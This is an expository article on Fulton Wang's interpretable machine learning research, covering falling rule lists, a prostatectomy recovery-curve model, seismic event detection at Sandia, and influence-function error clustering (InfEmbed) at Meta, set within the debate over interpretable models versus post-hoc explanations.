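# Fulton Wang's work on interpretable machine learning, from MIT to Guide Labs

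## Who Fulton Wang is and the main approaches to understanding a model

Fulton Wang is a machine learning researcher who works on interpretability, the study of how people can understand what a trained model has learned and why it makes its predictions. Wang earned a PhD at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist best known for arguing that important decisions should rely on models people can understand. Wang later worked at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, and at Meta, which owns Facebook.

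Researchers have disagreed for years about how to make models understandable. Some build models simple enough to read, while others accept models that nobody can read and build separate tools to examine them after training. *Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning System via Model Interpretability* (Chen, 2023), a doctoral thesis that Rudin supervised at Duke University, describes these as two schools of thought. Wang has published in both. At MIT, Wang and Rudin designed readable models for medical risk. At Meta, Wang and several co-authors built a tool that traces a trained network's mistakes back to its training data. *Thesis Summary* (Wang, 2018) already included plans to work on both approaches, so the work at Meta need not reflect a change of mind. Some accounts also name Wang as a co-founder of Guide Labs, a San Francisco company that trains large models to be interpretable from the start,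 but the company's public listing names only the researcher Julius Adebayo as founder.

### Where Wang has worked

Papers and public pages fix Wang's affiliation at a handful of moments.

- 2015, MIT. Wang and Rudin (2015), in *Falling Rule Lists*, gave Wang's affiliation as MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) and its Sloan School of Management.
- 2018, MIT. Wang completed a PhD in electrical engineering and computer science, with Rudin as advisor. The thesis, *Addressing two issues in machine learning* (2018), covers interpretability and dataset shift, the mismatch between the data a model learns from and the data it meets in use.
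- 2019, Sandia. Wang and Pinar (2019), in *Multiple Instance Learning*, a set of slides from Sandia's site in Livermore, California, gave a Sandia email address for Wang.
- 2023, Meta. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, gave Wang's affiliation as Meta in a paper for that December's NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.
- Guide Labs, no date for Wang. Y Combinator's *Guide Labs* page puts the company's founding in 2023 and its place in Y Combinator's start-up programme in winter 2024.

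These sources show Wang's affiliation only on particular dates. No public page found so far gives the year Wang started at MIT, or the month Wang joined or left Sandia or Meta. The longest gap is between the 2019 slides and the 2023 paper. An automatically generated bibliography, *Fulton Wang*, lists at least ten publications between 2015 and 2024, including papers from 2021 and 2022, but no affiliation has been found for those two years.

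In the thesis acknowledgements, Chen mentions summer internships at Microsoft Research and Meta and thanks two mentors, Rich Caruana and Wang, for "showing me different perspectives on interpretable machine learning". Caruana worked at Microsoft, so Wang was very probably the mentor at Meta, in the summer of 2023 or earlier. Searches found no personal page for Wang and no Google Scholar, OpenReview or LinkedIn profile, though they may have missed one. They also found nothing that dates Wang's time at Guide Labs.

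### The basic terms, in one hospital

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will return within thirty days of discharge. It has records of 5,000 past discharges, which include each patient's age, diagnoses, earlier admissions, length of stay, and whether the patient returned. A learning algorithm fits a model to those records, and the model then estimates each new patient's probability of returning. A nurse who has time to phone twenty patients a day wants to know which ones to call and why.

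An *interpretable model* is one whose form or predictions a person can understand directly. Here it might be a short ordered list of rules, such as this one with invented figures: if the patient has had three or more admissions in the past year, the risk is 40%; otherwise, if the patient has heart failure, it is 25%; for everyone else it is 8%. The nurse can see which rule applied to a given patient. If the hospital has just started home visits for people with heart failure, the nurse also knows that the 25% figure is probably out of date. Wang and Rudin's falling rule list is an ordered list of rules in which the predicted risk never rises from one rule to the next.

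Now suppose the hospital trains a neural network with a few million adjustable numbers on the same records. Nobody can tell what the network will do by reading those numbers. Researchers call such a model a black box, a term they also use for a model whose workings a company keeps secret. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training.

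A feature importance explanation ranks the entries in a patient's record by how much they moved the score. A common method is to run many slightly altered copies of the record through the network, fit a small weighted sum to the results, and use the weights as the explanation, although the network itself never computes that sum. A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change that would have altered the outcome. For example, this patient would have dropped off the nurse's list with one fewer earlier admission. A concept-based explanation uses broader ideas, such as frailty, that may not appear as a column in the data.

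*Training data attribution* means estimating which training examples shaped a given output or error. The direct method is to delete one past patient, retrain the network, and measure how much the prediction changes. Doing this for every record would take 5,000 rounds of training. Influence functions, which the 2023 paper from Meta relies on, instead estimate the change without retraining. If the network gave a low risk to a patient who returned within a week, attribution might trace the error to a few hundred old records from one clinic that never wrote down when its patients returned. The fault would then be in the data, which the hospital can do something about.

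A *foundation model* is a large model trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. The hospital might take a language model trained on a great deal of public text and adapt it to read doctors' discharge notes. Everything above is harder with such a model because it has billions of adjustable numbers, its input is free prose, and most of its training data came from outside the hospital.

### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

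Rudin argued against the post-hoc approach in "Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead", published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. Her argument concerns decisions that can seriously harm someone, such as those in medicine or criminal justice, and relies largely on a dilemma.

If an explanation *g* gave the same answer as the hospital's network *f* for every patient, the hospital could use *g* instead of *f*. If *g* sometimes gives a different answer, it misdescribes *f* for those patients. An explanation that agrees with the network 90% of the time would be wrong about roughly two of the twenty patients on the nurse's list on an average day, and the nurse has no way to tell which two.

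The dilemma works best against explanations that try to imitate the model, and many do not. A feature ranking is closer to a summary, which can leave things out without being false. Rudin replies that such summaries often leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected a network's output, but it does not show how the network used them. In Rudin's example, which used a photograph of a husky, the map explaining the label "husky" looked much like the map explaining the label "flute".

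Rudin argued that for data in tables with meaningful columns, black boxes are usually not much more accurate than simple models, because careful preparation of the data tends to close the gap. If they were far more accurate, a hospital might reasonably accept a poor explanation in exchange for catching many more patients at risk. The main example was COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. An algorithm called CORELS produced a simple model that predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS.

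Data from one county is not enough to support a general claim, but Rudin offered a broader reason to expect the same elsewhere. For many problems, many quite different models predict about equally well. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set, after a term that the statistician Leo Breiman introduced. If the set is large, it has a fair chance of containing a readable model. Wang and Rudin had similarly reported in 2015 that their own readable models sometimes lost accuracy, though generally not much.

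This is a reason for optimism but far from a guarantee, because the hospital's data might have a small Rashomon set. Even if a good readable model exists, finding it can be computationally hard and usually requires people who know the subject. Rudin acknowledged both difficulties, and also that a company may struggle to charge for a model that customers can copy onto a card.

COMPAS also shows how explaining a secret model can go wrong. Chen uses COMPAS as an example of harm, citing studies that found it overestimated the risk of African American defendants. Rudin drew a different lesson. Reporters at the news organisation ProPublica could not see inside COMPAS, so they fitted a statistical approximation to its scores, and the approximation depended on race. An approximation can depend on race even when the original model does not, for example if the original uses age in a way that the approximation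 fails to capture. So the analysis could not establish how COMPAS itself used race. If COMPAS had been a published rule list, nobody would have needed to approximate it, and the argument could have moved on to whether the rules were fair.

A typing error can also change a defendant's COMPAS score without anyone noticing, because the score draws on more than a hundred pieces of information. A rule based on age and earlier offences would take the defendant a minute to check.

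Rudin proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box where an interpretable model with the same performance exists. A milder version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. This seems hard to object to. It would at least show how often black boxes are actually more accurate, and a hospital that had never tried the rule list would have to try it.

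### The case for post-hoc tools

Rudin's proposal is meant for people who are choosing a model, but someone has often already chosen one. A hospital may have bought a network that reads x-rays, and its doctors may rely on it. Replacing it could take years, if a replacement exists, and in the meantime someone has to find out where it fails. Only a tool that works on a finished model can help with that. Many post-hoc tools also work on any type of model, an advantage that Chen acknowledges before choosing the other approach.

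Short, readable models work less well for images and language. Every column in the readmissions table means something, so a nurse can understand a rule that mentions "earlier admissions". A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a short list of rules about pixel brightness would be hard to understand and useless for detecting fractures. Words pose much the same problem because their meaning depends on the words around them. The hospital therefore has no short, readable model of comparable accuracy for images or text, and a policy of preferring interpretable models only when they perform equally well doesn't help it choose.

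Yet these models go wrong in ways people need to discover. Wang and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to detect hip fractures from one hospital's x-rays and is then used at another. It may have learned to treat the signature of the first hospital's scanner as a sign that a fracture is present or absent. The records don't show which x-rays carry that signature, so staff cannot sort the errors by scanner. Chen cites research on real networks that detected COVID-19 from chest x-rays and may have relied on the patient's position and on the markers that label left and right. Such networks can do well on the original data and badly elsewhere, and their high test scores would hide the problem.

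How faithful an explanation needs to be also depends on its purpose. If the hospital uses one to justify a decision to a patient, a 10% error rate is a serious defect. An engineer looking for a bug can tolerate more errors, because the engineer can test the explanation and loses only an afternoon if it is wrong. If attribution points to the clinic with the missing returns, the engineer can correct those records, retrain the network and see whether the errors go away. So the two camps are partly arguing about different uses of explanations, and Rudin's strongest points concern justification.

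That defence is weaker for the largest models, where many leads go untested because retraining a foundation model takes far more compute than retraining a readmissions model. The results of some tools are also easy to over-interpret. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) discuss this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a Guide Labs paper that Wang did not co-author. They accept that post-hoc tools are useful, but point out that a probe (a small classifier that looks for a piece of information inside a network) can show that the information is there without showing that the network uses it. The hospital might find that its language model encodes a patient's income and still not know whether income affects the readmission score.

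Despite the difficulty with pixels, models for images can be interpretable if they don't have to be short. Rudin's student Chen modified image networks so that directions in their internal representation line up with concepts people can name. This makes part of the computation understandable, though the network is still large. Madsen and colleagues apply a related idea to language models, building in the named concepts during training. Both approaches require someone to supply concepts that cover the information the model needs. A radiologist could list many of the concepts for x-rays, but a model that processes any text needs a list of tens of thousands, and its designers still have to leave room for concepts the list misses.

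## Readable models built at MIT with Cynthia Rudin

Doctors deciding which patient to see first usually check for the most serious signs, then for less serious ones. A falling rule list follows the same order, so someone looking only for the patients in most danger can read the first few rules and stop. A decision tree can spread its high-risk groups across several branches, so finding them all may require reading the whole tree.

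In the 2018 thesis summary, Wang said he built such models because people are more likely to trust and use a model if they understand it and can learn something from it. Doctors can also check the order of the rules against the similar ranking they probably have in mind.

### How the algorithm builds a list

The algorithm first collects candidate rules from records, which must be made up of yes-or-no features such as "has bed sores". A standard program called FPGrowth finds combinations of features that often occur together. Wang and Rudin kept combinations of at most two features that covered at least 5% of the records. For the hospital data described below, this left 103 candidates, which can form almost 10 quadrillion different ordered lists of eight rules.

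Wang and Rudin compared lists using a Bayesian model, which gives every possible list a probability before any outcomes are considered. The user sets the expected length, which was eight rules in the experiments. Wang and Rudin gave every candidate rule the same chance of appearing, though a user can favour some over others. The model then uses the data to raise the probability of lists whose risk figures fit what happened to the patients.

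The model calculates risk so that it never rises from one rule to the next down the list, whatever the data. It works with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Patients who match no rule have odds of *K*, which can be any positive number. Going up the list, the model multiplies the odds by a new factor at each rule, and no factor can be smaller than 1. If *K* is 0.1 and the two factors above it are 2 and 3, the odds from bottom to top are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, which correspond to risks of about 9%, 17% and 38%.

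The last step is the search, which uses simulated annealing. It repeatedly changes the current list at random by swapping two rules or by replacing, adding or removing one. It then finds the best risk figures for the new list and scores it. The search always accepts an improvement, and sometimes accepts a slightly worse list so it doesn't get stuck. Most decision-tree algorithms, by contrast, choose one split at a time from the top and never go back. Wang and Rudin ran 5,000 steps, which took less than two minutes on each dataset. They also provided a sampling method that draws many plausible lists to show users how uncertain the choice of list is.

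### Classifying one patient by hand

Wang and Rudin's main experiment used early data from a collaboration with a large US hospital. The task was to predict which of 7,944 patients, none with a history of readmissions, would return within 30 days. The records had 33 features. Trained on all of them, the algorithm produced this list:

| Rule | Risk of readmission | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| If bed sores and missed appointments | 33.25% | 770 |
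| Else if poor prognosis and maximum care | 28.42% | 278 |
| Else if poor condition and missed appointments | 24.63% | 337 |
| Else if bed sores | 19.81% | 308 |
| Else if suicidal or violent thoughts and missed appointments | 18.21% | 291 |
| Else if maximum care | 13.84% | 477 |
| Else if missed appointments | 6.00% | 1,127 |
| Else if mood problems | 4.45% | 1,325 |
| Everyone else | 0.88% | 3,031 |

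"Poor prognosis" means the patient needs palliative care, "poor condition" covers frailty, neglect and malnutrition, and "maximum care" means the patient cannot leave bed.

One example is a patient who cannot leave bed and has bed sores, but has kept every appointment and does not need palliative care. The first and third rules do not apply because they require a missed appointment, and the second does not apply because it requires a poor prognosis. The fourth requires only bed sores, so it applies, and the patient's risk is 19.81%. The patient also fits the sixth rule, but the list uses only the first rule that applies. If the patient had missed one appointment, the first rule would have applied and the risk would have been 33.25%.

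Each figure gives the risk only for patients who match none of the earlier rules. Many patients who miss appointments match an earlier rule with a much higher risk, so the 6% beside "missed appointments" is not the risk for everyone who misses them. A reader who looks at one line alone can easily misread it.

The list concentrates the risk well. By the printed figures, the first three rules cover 17% of the patients and about 56% of the readmissions. The algorithm learned from these same patients, so the list will probably perform somewhat less well on new ones.

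### What readability cost in accuracy

To test the method on patients it had not seen, Wang and Rudin trained it on four fifths of the data and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been used for testing. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who returned above a random patient who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. They ran the same test on four public datasets.

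| Method | Readmissions | Spam | Mammograms | Breast | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling rule list | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Random forest | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Support vector machine | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Single decision tree (CART) | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.72 |

Wang and Rudin concluded that the rule list lost no accuracy on the readmission data. This conclusion is fair, because the gap between the rule list and logistic regression is about the size of the variation between test rounds. The list's wide lead over the support vector machine means less, because they could not explain why that method did so badly. On the public datasets, the list scored 0.03 to 0.06 below the best method, which is a real loss on the spam data.

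Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, did at least as well on every dataset as the random forest, which combines many trees and is hard to read. These results support Rudin's view that black boxes often gain little on data in tables, but they also show that the rule list's strongest competitor was another fairly simple model.

The table does not isolate how the falling order affects scores, because the lists also had few rules and at most two conditions in each. Wang and Rudin came closer in a smaller comparison, which used rules from another program, nFoil, in both a falling rule list and a plain list sorted by each rule's own risk. In the plain list, risk could still rise from one rule to the next. The two tied on readmissions at 0.75. The falling version scored 0.01 to 0.05 worse on three public datasets and 0.12 worse on the breast data, where scores varied by about as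 much between test rounds. The falling order therefore probably lowers scores somewhat, though nFoil supplied at most 25 rules per dataset and the difference may be smaller with better rules.

### A search that can rule lists out

Simulated annealing does not show how far its answer is from the best possible list, and it may spend a long time on lists that could never be the best. Rudin and her student Chen worked on both problems in *An Optimization Approach to Learning Falling Rule Lists* (2018). They replaced the Bayesian score with a simpler one, which counts mistakes on the training data and adds a small penalty for each rule. The user can weight a missed case several times as heavily as a false alarm.

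The algorithm can use this score to calculate a limit on how low an unfinished list could score once completed. Suppose the best complete list so far scores 0.30, where lower is better, and the algorithm has chosen the first three rules of a new one. If the new list could not score below 0.32 however it was finished, the algorithm can drop every list that begins with those three rules. It can also skip any rule that would leave a riskier group for the rest of the list.

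Chen and Rudin tested this on 45,211 records from a bank's marketing campaign, with 276 candidate rules. In all but a few early rounds, the algorithm had to consider fewer than 60 of them. It tended to find better lists sooner than the 2015 method. Chen and Rudin acknowledged that the comparison was somewhat uneven, because they judged both methods by a weighted error that only the new one is designed to minimise. The new search still picks rules at random, so it does not prove that its final list is the best. Chen and Rudin thought an exhaustive search was feasible but did not run one.

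Chen and Rudin also found a weakness in the strict falling order. Suppose a dataset has 19 people, 14 of whom have the outcome. A rule covers 11 people, of whom 8 (73%) have the outcome, compared with 6 of the other 8 (75%). The strict method must reject this rule, even though the difference is very likely due to chance. Chen and Rudin's "softly falling" lists allow such rules at a penalty and lower the second figure from the observed 75% to 73%, so that the printed figures don't rise.

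### Ordering groups by how much a treatment helps

The patients at highest risk of readmission are not always the ones a treatment would help most. *Causal Falling Rule Lists* (Wang and Rudin, 2017) adapts the method to rank groups by treatment effect, the difference a treatment makes to the outcome. The model fits a regression within each group to adjust for other differences between people, and it forces the effect to fall from one group to the next. As with any such adjustment, the estimates are reliable only if the data include every important difference between treated and untreated people.

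The example used 1995 US census data on the hourly wages of 7,548 people. The "treatment" was being male, though Wang and Rudin acknowledged that nobody could actually assign it. The estimated gap in favour of men was $5.49 an hour in the top group, white people in professional jobs, and $0.55 among people who matched no rule.

Wang and Rudin checked these figures against matching, a standard method that compares men with women who have similar characteristics. Matching gave $4.01 for the top group. Wang and Rudin wrote that the falling order inevitably inflates the effects. Their figures suggest a more serious problem, that the falling order, imposed to make the ranking readable, may have changed the ranking the list is meant to provide. The fifth group, people outside government jobs with no college education, contains more than half the sample. Its gap is $1.86 in the list but $2.73 under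 matching, which would move it up to second place, though matching can be wrong too.

### A model built to match what urologists expect

Wang's model of recovery after prostate surgery uses a stronger constraint. Wang, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling Recovery Curves With Application to Prostatectomy*, wanted to show men who were considering removal of the prostate how their sexual function would probably change. Urologists expect a sharp drop followed by a gradual recovery to a level no higher than before. The model can produce only curves of that shape:

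function at time *t* = *S* × [1 − *A* − *B*(1 − *A*)e^(−*t*/*C*)]

*S* is the man's score before surgery, on a scale from 0 to 1. *A* is the share he loses permanently, *B* sets the extra loss just after surgery, and *C* sets how slowly that extra loss fades. If a man starts with a score of 0.8, and *A* is 0.4, *B* is 0.7 and *C* is five months, his score falls to about 0.14 straight after surgery, reaches 0.45 after a year and levels off at 0.48. Since *A* and *B* must lie between 0 and 1, his curve can never end above 0.8.

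The model estimates the three numbers from a man's age and his score before surgery. It also favours forecasts with a single peak, where one curve is most likely and the others are spread around it. Wang wrote in the thesis summary that a doctor would distrust a forecast with two peaks because it would look like two predictions for the same patient.

Wang and colleagues fitted the model to surveys of 237 men over four years. It was about as accurate as separate regressions for each survey date, which gave jagged forecasts that were harder to read. Men under 55 tended to lose a smaller share of their function in the long run, as did men who started with high scores. The paper reports no test of whether patients or urologists trusted the forecasts more.

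Experts may well trust a model that always matches their beliefs, but they cannot use it to find their mistakes. Wang and colleagues started with data on 304 men. They removed 17 whose function was already very low, then another 50 whose fitted curve ended above their level before surgery. They excluded the 50 because the model was meant for men who would not use an erectile aid, and the surveys had not recorded who used one. The team's urologist judged that a man without an aid had a negligible chance of ending above his starting level, so the team took such a result as a sign that he had used one.

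The urologist's expectation may have been right, but a good fit to the remaining 237 men cannot confirm it, because the same expectation was used both to shape the curve and to decide which men to include. The 50 excluded men were about one in six of those left after the first round of exclusions. If some of them recovered that well without help, the forecasts are too pessimistic.

Later studies support the expectation for the average man. *Impact of Age, Marital Status, Smoking, and Alcohol Consumption* (2025) found that sexual function had not returned to its earlier level in any group a year after surgery. But Yang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *One-year urinary and sexual outcome trajectories among prostate cancer patients*, found that 11 of 332 men, or 3.3%, had clearly better sexual function a year after surgery than before it. They warned that average curves can hide such men. Eleven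 cases were too few to show whether erectile aids explained the improvement. The 3.3% figure is not directly comparable with Wang's 50 men, because Yang and colleagues counted only gains of more than 12 points out of 100 and stopped at one year.

The preference for a single peak may also have hidden a group of patients who lost all function at first. About 45 of the 237 men had a larger initial drop than the model predicted, and all of them scored exactly zero on their first survey after surgery. Wang and colleagues considered letting the chance of a zero vary between patients, but decided that the zeros were probably noise. They may have been right, but these men were almost a fifth of the group, and a patient might want to know that this could happen to him, even if most men keep some function.

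A falling rule list carries less of this risk. The estimated risks must decrease down the list, but which rules come first depends on the data, so a doctor can still find an unexpected rule at the top. The recovery model's ceiling rules out one kind of surprise from the start. A reasonable safeguard would be to fit a second model without the ceiling, include the 50 men, and show urologists both results.

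### Groups that the data under-represent

Besides trust, Wang expressed concern about the harm that biased data can do, particularly when a model makes inaccurate predictions for groups that appear too rarely in its training data.

Covariate shift is a kind of dataset shift in which the mix of people changes but the same characteristics still lead to the same outcomes. The usual remedy gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new population. With many features, the weights become unreliable and a handful of examples can dominate. In *Extreme Dimension Reduction for Handling Covariate Shift* (2017), Wang and Rudin first compressed the features to three or fewer combinations, often just one, and calculated the weights from those. They looked for combinations that predict the outcome well and on which the two populations overlap.

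Compression can discard useful information, and Wang and Rudin reported that the method "helps sometimes but not always". In one simulation with 200 training examples, it cut the average error from 0.25 to 0.14. After they changed how the two useful features were related in the training data, the error rose to 0.22.

Wang and Rudin also tested the method on a US health survey, predicting depression among people aged 18 to 24, who made up about a tenth of the sample. A model trained only on that age group did far worse than models that also used data from older people. The new method's advantage was clearest when labelled data were scarce, and it shrank with 1,500 examples. All the models that used older people's data relied on the assumption that people with the same recorded characteristics are equally likely to be depressed at any age, which Wang and Rudin noted might not be true.

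A second project addressed predictions that are consistently too high or too low for a particular subgroup, such as young women with low incomes. The number of possible subgroups grows exponentially with the number of features, so nobody can check them one by one. *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (Zhang and Neill, 2016) presented a fast search for the subgroup with the strongest evidence of bias. By 2018 Wang was working with Zhang and Neill to train a classifier that this search would not flag.

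Wang worked with the police department in Cambridge, Massachusetts, using a related search to find clusters of similar crimes that one person had probably committed. The thesis summary doesn't include results. This project is easy to confuse with *Learning to Detect Patterns of Crime* (2013), which Rudin co-authored and which also used Cambridge police data, but that paper's first author was Tong Wang, a different researcher.

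According to the summary, the falling rule list paper won a 2015 student paper competition run by a section of the American Statistical Association and was a finalist for a student prize from INFORMS, an operations research society. The summary also lists a best poster award for the prostate model at a 2014 conference.

Wang planned to keep building models that explain their own decisions and indicate when they are confident, perhaps in new areas such as reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. Wang also wanted to develop post-hoc explanations of black-box models, an approach Rudin argued against in print the following year. Some would avoid revealing sensitive or proprietary information, and others would connect explanations of single predictions with explanations of how the whole model behaves.

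## Research at Sandia and Meta, and tracing errors to training data

At Sandia, Wang worked on detecting faint seismic waves. The International Monitoring System, a network of about 120 stations, monitors for nuclear blasts, though most of what it detects is earthquakes. In 2019 detection relied on thresholds chosen by hand for each frequency band. Wang, Ali Pinar and Jaideep Ray wanted to learn the thresholds from past events, but nobody had recorded the band in which each event appeared. They used multiple instance learning, a method for data in which only groups of examples, called bags, have labels. Each bag was 20 minutes of signal, and its examples were that signal filtered to different bands. The label showed only whether a known event occurred in those 20 minutes. The model estimates the probability that each band contains an event, and counts the bag as containing one if at least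 one band does.

This model had an AUROC of 0.77, the same as a random forest and better than the 0.71 of ordinary logistic regression, and it identified the band where the event probably was. A second version, which learned thresholds like the hand-chosen ones, missed 27.5% of events, compared with 43% for a simple automatic rule, but it had 20% false alarms, compared with the rule's 4%. Wang, Pinar and Ray had no labels for checking the bands, and many different answers can fit the same bag labels, so they wanted a model that could estimate its uncertainty. Wang and Pinar presented one in *The Multiple Instance Learning Gaussian Process Probit Model* (2021). Its probabilities matched actual frequencies better than those of an earlier model of the same kind on all 20 datasets in a standard text collection, and it had a higher AUROC on 51 of 59 other datasets.

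### How an influence function works

The seismic model was designed to be readable. At Meta, Wang worked on post-hoc tools, which the 2018 thesis summary had listed among future plans. Some were for ordinary users. *Explainable Interfaces for Rapid Gaze-Based Interactions in Mixed Reality* (Yu, Harris and colleagues, 2024), which lists Wang among its 15 authors, reports a study of 32 people in which those who saw explanations of an eye-tracking model selected targets more accurately (an F1 score of 0.92, against 0.83 without explanations). Wang's main published work at Meta was for engineers and concerned training data attribution.

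Suppose the hospital wants to know how one old record affected its network's prediction for one new patient. An influence function estimates this from three quantities:

influence = (gradient of the training example) × (inverse Hessian) × (gradient of the test example)

The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. The gradient of the training example describes how the loss on the old record would change if each adjustable number in the network moved slightly, so it shows how strongly that record influenced each number during training. The gradient of the test example describes how the loss on the new patient would change. The Hessian describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the network's final numbers. Removing one record barely moves the numbers if the loss curves sharply, because moving them would raise the loss on the other records, but it can move them a long way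 if the curve is shallow.

Suppose a model has one adjustable number, the two gradients are 2 and 3, and the curvature is 4. The influence is 2 × 3 ÷ 4, or 1.5. With 5,000 training records, deleting the old record would raise the loss on the new patient by about 1.5 ÷ 5,000, or 0.0003. A positive influence therefore means the old record helped with this patient, and a negative one means it did harm.

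### Replacing a matrix that is too large to invert

The Hessian is a table with one row and one column for each of a model's adjustable numbers. One of Wang's experiments used a model with 8.9 million of them, so its Hessian would have about 79 trillion entries. No ordinary computer could store that table, let alone invert it. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang, who proposed influence functions for neural networks in 2017, avoided storing the Hessian by estimating its effect on one gradient at a time, but they had to repeat that slow calculation for every example.

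Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, found a way to do most of the computation once. A program can multiply the Hessian by a list of numbers without writing out the Hessian itself. Their method, Arnoldi iteration, starts with a random list and repeatedly multiplies it by the Hessian, each time removing whatever overlaps with the earlier results. Multiplication stretches a list most in the directions where the loss curves most sharply, so after about 200 rounds the results tend to contain those directions. Restricted to these results, the Hessian becomes a table of about 200 by 200, which is easy to analyse. The program keeps perhaps the 50 sharpest directions and can then invert the Hessian by dividing by just 50 curvatures. This is a low-rank approximation, meaning that it ignores the other directions.

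Schioppa and colleagues argued for keeping the sharpest directions because errors in the estimated Hessian do the most damage in the shallow ones. That choice leaves out the directions that count most in an exact inverse, where dividing by a small curvature gives a larger result. They tested the approximation on a network with only 3,000 adjustable numbers, small enough for the exact calculation. When they deliberately mislabelled some training images, the approximation found them better than the exact Hessian did, provided it kept enough directions. On a network with 800,000 numbers, it was about 10,000 times faster than Koh and Liang's procedure. Finding bad labels doesn't establish that the scores match what retraining would show.

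Version 0.8 of Captum, Meta's open-source library of interpretability methods for models built with PyTorch, includes two influence methods. `NaiveInfluenceFunction` computes the full Hessian and analyses it directly. This is slow and practical only for small models, but engineers can use it to check faster methods. `ArnoldiInfluenceFunction` uses the approach of Schioppa and colleagues. After a setup step that takes some time, it needs only one gradient and one multiplication for each new example.

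Wang contributed the naive method in a public code change, *add NaiveInfluenceFunction*, and described the design of both it and the Arnoldi method there. The description included tests that check the naive method against linear regression, where the right answer is known, and that the two methods agree on small networks. The Arnoldi code was a separate change, and its author is not clear from this record. Wang had also worked on Captum's older influence methods, which compare gradients at several saved points in training and need no Hessian. In *update tracin influence API*, Wang changed how users supply test data to those older methods.

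### Grouping errors that have the same cause

An influence score concerns one training example and one test example, but an engineer with 500 errors to fix would prefer to see them sorted into a few groups. Slice discovery aims to find such groups, as does InfEmbed, the method that Wang and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2023. Wang and Julius Adebayo contributed equally. Adebayo, who then worked at the biotechnology company Genentech, had already criticised the use of other post-hoc explanations to find a model's faults.

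Earlier methods looked for groups with low accuracy. Wang and colleagues also required coherence, meaning that the errors in a group should be "wrong for the same reason". They described each test example by its influence scores from every training example, and treated two errors as having the same cause if the same training examples helped and harmed both predictions to similar degrees. In the hospital example, each error would have a list of 5,000 scores, and the errors in a coherent group would have similar lists.

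With millions of training examples, the lists become too long to compare. InfEmbed replaces each list with an influence embedding, usually 100 numbers long, which it calculates from the example's gradient and the Arnoldi approximation. Multiplying two embeddings entry by entry and adding the results gives the approximate influence of one example on the other. Wang and colleagues proved that the distance between two full lists is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between their embeddings, so errors with similar embeddings also have similar lists.

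InfEmbed then groups the embeddings with the standard K-means algorithm. The user chooses the number of groups, and the algorithm assigns each example to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. Few people know in advance how many groups they want, so a second version, InfEmbed-Rule, lets the user ask for groups with, for example, at least 25 examples and at most 40% accuracy. It keeps splitting the data until it finds such groups or the pieces become too small.

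To explain a group, the engineer looks at its slice opponents, the training examples that hurt it most. InfEmbed adds up the group's embeddings and finds the training examples with the most negative influence on that total. In the hospital, these might be the old records from the clinic that never recorded returns.

### Why similar mistakes end up together

Wang and colleagues showed what the method responds to in a simplified case, which uses only the network's last layer and leaves out the Hessian. The similarity of two examples is then a product of two parts:

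similarity = (product of their margins) × (product of their representations)

The representation is the list of numbers that reaches the last layer, and it reflects what the network has detected in the input. The margin is the true answer minus the predicted probabilities.

Suppose two patients both returned to hospital, but the network gave each a 10% chance of returning. With "returns" listed first, the truth is (1, 0) and the prediction is (0.1, 0.9), so each patient's margin is (0.9, −0.9). The product of their margins is 0.9 × 0.9 + (−0.9) × (−0.9), or 1.62. A third patient did not return, although the network gave a 90% chance of returning. This patient's margin is (−0.9, 0.9), and its product with either of the others is −1.62.

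The formula then multiplies these figures by the product of the representations. If that product is 0.5 for each pair, the first two patients have a similarity of 0.81 and the pair with opposite errors has −0.81. If the network's representations of the first two patients were completely different, their similarity could fall to zero even though the network made the same mistake about both. A patient who returned and had a predicted 99% chance of returning has a margin of only (0.01, −0.01). The product of this margin and the first patient's is 0.018, so confident correct predictions have little effect on the grouping.

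### What InfEmbed found

The largest test used dcbench, a collection of 1,235 models whose makers had planted errors by making a class rare, adding a misleading correlation, or corrupting labels. Wang and colleagues compared InfEmbed with Domino, which relies on a separate model to represent the data and was then the best method on this benchmark. They scored each method by the share of the top ten examples in a discovered group that belonged to the group with the planted error.

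| Data | Method | Rare class | Misleading correlation | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | InfEmbed | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| | Domino | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Medical images | InfEmbed | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| | Domino | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Medical time series | InfEmbed | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| | Domino | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

InfEmbed performed best on everything except medical time series with wrong labels. Wang and colleagues also reported that its groups were more coherent, but this is weaker evidence because they measured coherence by the same quantity that InfEmbed is designed to minimise.

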